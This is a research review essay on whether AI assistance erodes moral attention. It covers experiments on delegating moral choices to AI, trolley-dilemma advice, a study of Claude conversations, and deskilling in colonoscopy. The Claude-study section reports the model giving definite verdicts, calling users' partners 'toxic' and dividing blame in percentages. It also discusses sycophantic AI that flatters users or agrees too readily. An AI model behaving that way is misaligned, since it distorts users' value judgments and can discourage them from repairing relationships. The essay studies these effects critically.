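Engelmann and colleagues tried to find out what made the dial so tempting. All 788 participants used it. For half, its ends read "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and for the other half, "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Independently of the labels, half of the participants could preview what the algorithm would report at each setting.

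The preview didn't reduce cheating. On the dial's seven-point scale, participants with the preview chose 4.28 on average and those without it chose 4.09, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with the preview hadn't ignored it, since they tried more settings and predicted the algorithm's reports more accurately. The labels had a larger effect, with the average setting falling from 4.80 with "profit" to 3.56 with "cheating" (Cohen's d of about 0.58).

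This is a problem for the simplest version of the wiggle-room explanation. If people like the dial because they can't be sure what the machine will do, showing them what it will do should have made them more honest. Fading explains the result better, because the preview only gave participants more figures, while the new labels presented those figures as a matter of honesty. Participants' written explanations also fit fading. Those who saw the moral labels more often said they had wanted to be honest, and those who saw the neutral labels more often said they had wanted the money. Of the results on delegating to AI, this one comes closest to evidence about whether people notice the moral issue.

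But the word "cheating" both reminds people of a moral issue and takes away an excuse, because nobody can choose "maximize cheating" and say they were only after profit. The old label may also have misled some participants about the rules. Someone who sees a "maximize profit" setting in a paid experiment could reasonably think the researchers were happy for her to use it. Participants did rate high settings as more permissible under the neutral labels.

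Some people cheated knowingly. With the neutral labels, 31% of participants chose the highest setting, and with the moral labels, about 20% still did. So roughly two-thirds of the most extreme cheating persisted even when it was labeled as cheating, and fading can account for at most the remaining third.

Engelmann and colleagues also found that the more people cheated, the more they underestimated what the algorithm would earn for them, even though they could win a bonus for accuracy. Mistakes alone would produce at least part of this apparent self-deception, because people who chose the highest setting could only guess the correct total of 60 or something lower.

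### Handing over a hard choice

Participants in these experiments could earn more by cheating, but Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied a choice from which participants had nothing to gain. They could let a $5 donation go to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. They could also delegate the choice and never learn the outcome. Half of them could delegate to an AI and half to another participant. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten.

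Participants delegated more often when they could use an AI than when they could use a person, although earlier research had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. In Study 1, which had 800 participants, most of them students, 17% delegated to an AI when they could and 6.75% to a person. In Study 2, which had 894 participants in Germany and 3,949 in the United States, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. It therefore imitated the kind of people to whom other participants declined to delegate, although participants weren't told this.

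The percentages that Hüholt and Szech report for Study 1 correspond to about 68 people who delegated to the AI and 27 who delegated to another participant. Almost the same number in each group, 13 and 12, said they wanted to hand over responsibility. But 30 people said the AI would decide better, while only one said this about another participant. Either people really believed the AI would decide better, or this was a more respectable reason to give for delegating.

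Study 2 tested this by making the decision hypothetical for some participants. People who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the choice was real and 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical. People who could only delegate to another person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people convince themselves to trust an AI when they want to avoid making a real decision.

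That is plausible, but the effect is small (Cohen's d = 0.17). People may also think harder about what an AI can do when they are actually about to rely on it, and form a better opinion of it without deceiving themselves. The effect on delegation was modest too. When the choice was hypothetical, the rate of delegation to the AI fell from 29.7% to 25.9%, or by about an eighth. The paper describes delegation to the AI as 40% less likely in that case, but that figure comes from comparing the change for the AI with the opposite change for human delegates.

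People who delegated felt 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale, and those who delegated to the AI felt a further 0.24 points less responsible. Since people chose whether to delegate, those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to do so.

The study provides little evidence about whether people fail to see a moral issue, because the researchers described the dying children to everyone. In Study 1, 68% of participants called the choice morally significant or very significant. In Study 2, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. We would expect the opposite if people delegated because they hadn't noticed a dilemma. Hüholt and Szech write that their findings support Vallor's worry about the loss of moral skills. The experiments show that people want to delegate moral decisions, which is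 a precondition for losing skills through lack of practice, but they didn't measure anyone's skills.

### Paying for an intermediary

The clearest case of avoidance comes from a dictator game, in which one player divides $10 and the other has to accept the result. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), the player dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the other player a payment code. Around 35% chose this, even though it made the experiment take much longer. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program carried out the transfer instead of ChatGPT.

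Players who involved ChatGPT gave away significantly less. People with a stronger concern for others were more likely to use it, which counts against the explanation that selfish players were more drawn to it. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that using the AI made it less uncomfortable to be selfish. Fading doesn't easily explain this, because someone who sees no moral issue in keeping the money has no discomfort to escape, and so no reason to spend extra time involving an AI. Some players may have used ChatGPT out of curiosity, but that wouldn't explain why they gave less.

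In a related experiment, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*) used participants' decisions to train an algorithm. The less each person's decisions affected the algorithm, the more selfish those decisions were. This, too, is evidence about how people respond to sharing responsibility for an AI's choices, more than about whether they notice the moral issue.

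Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish, though. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports first results from Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis's study of four games. In three of them, people cooperated less when they acted through an AI. In the dictator game, they chose the generous option more often, which seems to conflict with Tontrup and Sprigman's result. The AI's role may explain the difference. Terrucha and Köbis had participants instruct an AI in advance, and someone who has to state a policy may think more about fairness than someone who only wants a messenger.

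People also sometimes avoid explanations of an AI's decisions. In two experiments with 393 and 492 participants, Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, showed people an AI's decision and let them choose whether to read the reasons for it. Most read them, but people who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to, especially when the AI had disagreed with them. Those who skipped the reasons in that case knew there was an opposing argument and chose not to read it. An AI system that explains the moral issues in a case will therefore be least useful to the people who most need to hear about them.

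### Can avoidance turn into blindness?

People who use an AI to escape blame must have some idea that there is something to be blamed for. Tontrup and Sprigman's players, the participants who wrote dishonest rules, and probably many of those who delegated a hard choice between charities had noticed the moral issue but gave up responsibility for it. The dial results remain ambiguous, and the effect of the dial's labels is the best evidence in these studies that some people hadn't been thinking about honesty at all. But this lapse occurred within a few minutes and went away when the researchers changed a word, so it doesn't show that using an AI had damaged anyone's ability to notice moral issues.

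Avoidance could still lead to such damage. The nurse may feel a little guilty the first time she leaves the night staff's notes unopened, but by the fiftieth time it may simply be how she does discharges. This would be the gradual slippage that Tenbrunsel and Messick describe, and rewards could speed it up. Terrucha and Köbis found that participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than deciding for themselves. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether their discomfort faded and, if it did, whether they also stopped noticing what had caused it.

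A hospital could test whether its nurses fail to notice relatives' problems or avoid them. It could put the night staff's notes one click away from each discharge plan, and add a line to some plans saying that the notes mention a concern about the family. If nurses leave the notes closed because they haven't thought about the family, the line should make them open the notes more often. If they are avoiding extra work, the line should help much less, and might even discourage them from opening the notes. The hospital could then tell half of the nurses that a social worker will deal with any problem they find. That offer should lead nurses who were avoiding the work to start opening the notes, but make little difference to those who only needed a reminder.

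## How far does AI advice shift users' moral judgments?

A nurse who does open the night staff's notes may then ask an AI system what she should do for the frightened husband. She can ignore the answer, so she hasn't handed over the whole decision, but experiments since 2023 suggest that the answer will often sway her. Participants in most of these experiments are told about the moral problem first, so the results are evidence about how people judge moral problems more than about whether they notice them.

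### Advice about a runaway trolley

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the researchers Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who then judged a similar dilemma, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. In the "bridge" dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on overall wellbeing, tend to favour pushing the stranger, while deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, tend to oppose it.

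In the bridge dilemma, 63% of participants thought pushing was right if ChatGPT had recommended it, compared with 25% if ChatGPT had advised against it. When the researchers told participants the advice came from "a moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

Yet 80% of participants said the advice hadn't influenced them. At least some participants were wrong about its effect, because the answers they said they would have given without advice still leaned towards whatever they had read, and the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. But many of the 80% may have been right. ChatGPT's advice could have produced the 38-point gap by changing only 19% of the answers, if it moved them in opposite directions in the two groups.

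Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether ChatGPT's influence came from its arguments. They gave 1,269 Americans the bridge dilemma. Some read a recommendation with reasons, and others read the same recommendation without them.

| Advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push |
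|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Neither the reasons nor the advisor's name made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and justify this to themselves afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated it as a weaker moral authority than the moral advisor, but rated its identically worded advice as more plausible. Some participants may also have followed the advice because they took it as a hint about the answer the researchers expected.

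ChatGPT also wrote the advice attributed to the moral advisor, so the experiment compared two labels rather than human and machine advice. The researchers counted only participants who could recall who had advised them and what the advice was. The percentages therefore describe people who paid attention, and advice probably has less effect on those who skim it. By the time of the experiment, in May 2023, ChatGPT had begun to recognise the trolley problem and no longer took a side, so the researchers used its answers from December 2022.

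### Everyday dilemmas and second thoughts

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) compared AI advice with human advice in four studies, which went beyond dilemmas about sacrificing people that few of us ever face. In one study, which used nine of these sacrificial dilemmas, deontological advice reliably produced more deontological choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. In another, which used twenty everyday dilemmas involving people who were socially close or distant, both altruistic and selfish advice changed what people chose.

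In another study, Wolff gave participants AI and human advice at the same time. Most people followed the advice when the two sources agreed. When the sources conflicted, people went by what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for AI or human advice. In the last study, participants received advice after making a decision. They were much less likely to stand by that decision when the advice opposed it, especially on everyday questions and when they had first chosen the utilitarian option in a sacrificial dilemma.

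Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors in any of the four studies. If that is right, the main worry about AI advice is that it is always available. Someone who might ask a friend about a moral problem once a month can ask a chatbot ten times a day.

The weak effect of utilitarian advice is harder to reconcile with the bridge experiment, where most people who read advice to push the stranger approved of pushing him. Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, so their results can't show how far each recommendation moved people. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, a Japanese study by Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), offers a rough baseline, since 27% of its participants approved of pushing the stranger before they saw any AI argument. If Americans are similar, advice against pushing changed few minds in the bridge experiment and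 advice in favour changed many, the reverse of Wolff's pattern. So which advice changes people's minds may depend on the dilemma and on what they already think.

Tamura and colleagues recruited 56 adults aged 19–28 and 74 aged 65–83. Each participant judged the bridge dilemma and a version in which someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. They then read aloud an argument against their decision, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and judged again.

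| Reversed their verdict | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Pushing the stranger | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The difference between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although older people's ratings shifted significantly more in the diversion dilemma. In the bridge dilemma, older people who changed their verdicts had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. Only 12% of the older group had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so unfamiliarity may explain part of any difference. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI didn't predict reversals.

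Without a group that judged twice and saw no argument, we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds anyway. The procedure may also have put pressure on participants, because an experimenter reminded each of them of her answer before showing her the case against it, and some may have concluded that they were wrong. Even so, these results and Wolff's last study suggest that judging first, which should reduce early closure, protects moral verdicts less than it protected the veterinary radiologists' diagnoses. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI can look at the X-ray again, while someone judging a dilemma has nothing comparable to check.

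### Models that argue for one moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether talking to an AI could change how people approach moral problems in general, beyond their verdict on a single dilemma. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, for two or three exchanges on average, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

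A single verdict doesn't reveal why someone rejects a harmful act. She may think the act is forbidden, or she may doubt that the benefits are large enough. Lyu and colleagues separated these motives by using ten dilemmas in which a harmful act would bring large benefits and ten in which a similar act would bring smaller ones, so that both theories condemn it. Write L for the share of acts that a person rejects when the benefits are large, and S for the share she rejects when they are small. The standard formulas for this method are:

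U = S − L

D = L ÷ (1 − U)

U, a user's utilitarian inclination, measures how much her verdicts depend on the benefits. D, her deontological inclination, measures how strongly she rejects harm when the benefits don't decide her verdict. Suppose she rejects 8 of 10 harmful acts with small benefits and 4 of 10 with large ones. Then U = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and D = 0.4 ÷ (1 − U) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. If she later rejects 9 and 5, U is still 0.4 but D rises to 0.83, which means she has become more opposed to harm without becoming less responsive to benefits.

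Each model moved people towards its own theory. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by a Cohen's d of 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large differences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The study had no group without AI, but the researchers assigned the models at random, so the models probably caused the differences between the groups.

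Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may simply have remembered the answers they had settled on. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

A second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that used no AI. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological model had a higher D (d = 0.77) and a lower U (d = −0.75). The utilitarian model raised U (d = 0.67) and left D about the same. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights and mandatory vaccination, which the models hadn't discussed. The researchers linked the rise in D to less willingness to vote for each of the 11, but found no such link for the rise in U. They suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing become wary of endorsing any change. The link between D and policy views is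 less certain than the models' effects on D and U, because the researchers controlled which model people talked to but not how far each person's D rose.

These scores are more informative about moral attention than a single verdict is, because moral attention includes giving due weight to what one notices. The utilitarian model apparently led people to give more weight to consequences. Whether this brought them closer to the due weight depends on which moral theory is right.

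### What a changed verdict leaves open

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and is deciding whether to apologise. She broke a promise, and her sister has been ill, which are both reasons to apologise. But her sister insulted her. Suppose she gives these considerations weights of 2, 2 and 3. The reasons to apologise add up to 4, so she decides to do it. Then she asks an AI system, which tells her that she did nothing wrong, and she changes her mind. This could have happened in several ways:

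| | Broken promise | Illness | Insult | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 2 | 2 | 3 | Apologise |
| She stops thinking about the illness | 2 | 0 | 3 | Don't apologise |
| She gives her sister's side less weight | 1 | 1 | 3 | Don't apologise |
| She defers to the AI system | 2 | 2 | 3 | Don't apologise |

*Moral deference* means adopting a moral judgment because someone or something else holds it. A woman who defers may still be well aware that her sister is ill, and she has noticed less only if she stops thinking about the illness. An unchanged verdict doesn't show that she noticed as much as before. If the insult had been trivial, with a weight of 1, she would still apologise after forgetting the illness, because her remaining reasons to apologise would outweigh the insult by 2 to 1. A study that recorded only her verdict would find no effect.

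In the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues, a bare recommendation to push the stranger, which mentions no feature of the situation, moved people as much as a recommendation with reasons. So most of the shift probably came from deference, or from undecided people using the advice as a tie-breaker. ChatGPT probably didn't need to draw people's attention to something new, or away from something, to change their answers.

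In other cases, a changed verdict may mean that the user has noticed more. In the Japanese study, GPT-4o's arguments covered five perspectives on each dilemma, and a participant who reversed her verdict may have realised that she had overlooked something. If so, her moral attention improved, at least for that dilemma.

Researchers could ask participants to list everything that matters in a case, then show AI advice to only some of them and ask everyone to list again. The case should include a morally important detail that the advice doesn't mention. If participants who read the advice mention that detail less often than those who didn't, the advice has probably narrowed what they notice, whatever verdict they reach.

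### Losing the sense of not knowing

Some striking results on AI advice come from questions that aren't moral. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a total of 1,372 people across three experiments short reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time.

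In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, small payments and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers people rejected from 20% to 42%.

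Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments measured participants' answers more directly than their scrutiny. Some participants may have read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Others may have reasonably expected an AI to be better at such puzzles than themselves. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

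Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people answer at all. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered factual questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants declined 17% to 44% of the questions without AI and 1% to 8% with it, depending on the experiment and on whether they were paid for accuracy. When accuracy didn't affect their pay, people with AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it (9% compared with 28%). In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

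The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically. Payments made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They also suggest that AI advice lowers how confident people need to be before they answer. A simpler explanation is that people may have kept the same threshold and passed it because the AI had made them too confident. Their figures fit this explanation. In the paid version, a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made sense only for someone who was more than 50% sure. Average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

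This could matter a great deal for moral attention, because uncertainty often keeps people looking. The psychiatric nurses, for example, felt uneasy before they could say what was wrong. If an AI system gives a nurse a confident answer at that moment, she may never work out what bothered her.

However, nobody in these two sets of experiments made a moral judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be limited to films, but people may be less willing to accept an AI's answer to a moral question than its answer about the colour of a uniform. They may also be more willing, because no one can look up the moral answer and prove them wrong. Researchers could run a moral version of the experiment in which participants can say "I need to know more", and count the questions they then ask.

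### Moral advice in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what people choose to bring to an AI system, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it might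 distort her action by drafting a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this means the user hands moral questions over to Claude. In mild cases, the user occasionally asks for its opinion. In moderate cases, the user regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". In severe cases, the user systematically relies on it for moral judgment.

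One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, and a stronger model rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic estimates that severe potential distortion occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments, 1 in 1,300 for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases involving value judgments daily.

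These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. On a test set, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, so a conversation rated "severe" could be one that a human would call moderate. Severe cases are also rare, so small errors matter. If the AI wrongly rated 1 in 4,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the conversations rated severe for value judgments.

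The concentration in personal topics is probably more reliable because the differences are so large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. In typical cases involving value judgments, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", Claude gave a definite verdict on them or on someone in their lives, and they rarely objected. In some severe cases, Claude called partners "toxic" or divided the blame in percentages.

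This isn't evidence that these users had become less able to notice what matters. Sharma and colleagues use the word "valueception" for a person's capacity to sense directly what matters to her. They say explicitly that their definition concerns the value judgments that result from this capacity, not the capacity itself. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone changed over time. Someone who asks Claude every night whether her partner is treating her fairly may be noticing less and less, or she may be asking because she notices a great deal.

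In the experiments, the researcher described the situation, but in these conversations the user does, so the AI mostly learns what she has noticed and chosen to mention. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister leaves out the broken promise, the AI may tell her that she did nothing wrong without having heard the main reason to think otherwise. It could ask what her sister would say, but the woman may not know.

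### Why people may like it

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers couldn't test whether the same users would have preferred a different response, and people in distress may have been grateful for any help. But if users had noticed these patterns and disliked them, we would expect lower ratings.

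Users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have actually made value judgments or taken actions that didn't fit their values. This is partly a result of how the researchers identified these conversations, since regret was one of the signs they looked for. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

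AI companies train models on *preference data*, records of which AI responses people prefer. If people prefer to be told that they are right, this training could make models more likely to tell them so. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores responses according to what people are likely to prefer, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and selected the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets. If the preference model had favoured disempowering responses, their share of the selected responses should have risen as the sets grew, but it barely changed. The preference model therefore didn't reward such responses much, but it didn't discourage them either.

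Sharma and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied real conflicts between people and found that talking to a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily, made people less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The finding doesn't show whether they had stopped thinking about the other person's feelings or had simply decided that they were in the right. But it suggests how bad advice could reduce moral attention later. If the woman never goes to see her sister, she won't hear the complaints that could teach her what she missed.

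## Do abilities decline once AI assistance is taken away?

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister asks an AI system about every family dispute for a year. When she next has to handle one without it, she may be worse at seeing her relatives' side, or as good as ever. Only a decline that shows up when people work without AI, called a harmful carry-over effect, would count as erosion of moral attention. Researchers have looked for carry-over effects in arithmetic, reading and detecting growths in the bowel, with mixed results. Nobody seems to have published such a test for moral attention.

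### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, the easiest similar to 5/6 − 1/3. About half had a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

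The second experiment repeated the first with more people and better screening. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. In all three experiments, people did better while they had the chatbot, then worse than the comparison group once they lost it. The table gives the results on the final three questions. Wrong answers are calculated as the questions participants neither solved nor skipped.

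| Experiment | Earlier help | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | Chatbot | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | None | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions | Chatbot | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | None | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | Chatbot | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | None | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the chatbot group, which probably left more people who were weak at math among the chatbot users. In the second experiment, they screened people with three easy problems before anyone had help, and the difference in solving was smaller (a Cohen's d of 0.20, compared with 0.45 in the first experiment). The difference in skipping (10%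 compared with 7%) could be due to chance.

### Less skill or less effort?

In each experiment, skipping explains at most about half of the gap in problems solved. In the first, for example, chatbot users solved 17 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 9 points more, but they would have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway.

Even the rest may not be a loss of skill, since adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in 13 minutes. The comparison group had just practised on a dozen problems without help, while many of the chatbot users had copied answers, so the comparison group may have learned more. That would be upskilling inhibition, where using AI keeps people from gaining a skill, rather than deskilling.

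Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. After getting answers in seconds, people may come to feel that a problem shouldn't take a minute, so working alone seems harder than it did before. They also don't find out what they can do if they never struggle through a problem themselves.

Later performance seemed to depend on how people had used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the hints may not explain the higher scores. People who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, which suggests that more able or motivated people were more likely not to use it.

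Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and acknowledge that the effect might be gone within hours. They cite longer studies with similar results, including one by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who had practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it.

None of this tests whether people notice a problem, because the fraction problems were shown to them on a screen. The results on persistence may still be relevant. A nurse who isn't convinced by the husband's "we'll be fine" has to keep asking, and she might stop sooner if she is used to instant answers. But nurses may be less affected, since most care about their patients more than participants had reason to care about fractions.

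### Doctors looking for growths

Colonoscopy is a closer parallel because the doctor has to notice something nobody has pointed out. She moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

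Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

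The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. This explanation combines a possible loss of attention with a weaker sense of responsibility, and the detection rate can't distinguish between them. The study also doesn't show whether the decline grew over time, as we would expect if the doctors were losing skill from lack of practice. If it appeared on the first AI-free day, a change in effort would be more likely than a loss of skill.

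### What else changed in Poland?

All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of one another, and the study had no comparison centre without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or busier doctors may have hurried.

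Hurrying would matter because doctors who withdraw the camera faster have less time to look. The researchers had no record of withdrawal times, which Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers an important gap (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). Zhou also thinks differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustments. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

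Another comparison in the study raises doubts about deskilling. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had ever used it. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for the loss. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The differences between 25.3% and the rates without AI, before and after its introduction, are small enough to be chance, so the comparison can't settle whether the doctors' skills declined.

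The other result is that doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas per patient with at least one before AI, and 1.92 afterwards. If they had been looking less carefully, they would probably have missed some second and third adenomas too. But this average is also imprecise.

In one of several letters responding to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but describe it as "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This is possible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the system off.

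In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking it. They think doctors may start to look for the marks instead of the growths. That would explain a lapse while the AI is on, but it would explain the Polish result only if the habit continued without the AI. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating" and say that better studies must determine whether the effect is real.

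### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Yuichi Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the percentages below can be compared within each row but not between countries.

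| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had it. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared once the statistical model accounted for differences between doctors.

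The Norwegian result counts against a large effect but does not rule out a smaller one. In Poland, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced Norwegian doctors, the multiplier for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A true value between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both studies and would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to between 23% and 26%.

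The Norwegian study could also have missed a decline. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have come to depend on it. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months separated the unaided examinations before AI from those after it, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. The study didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so the doctors could have become worse at spotting them without affecting the results.

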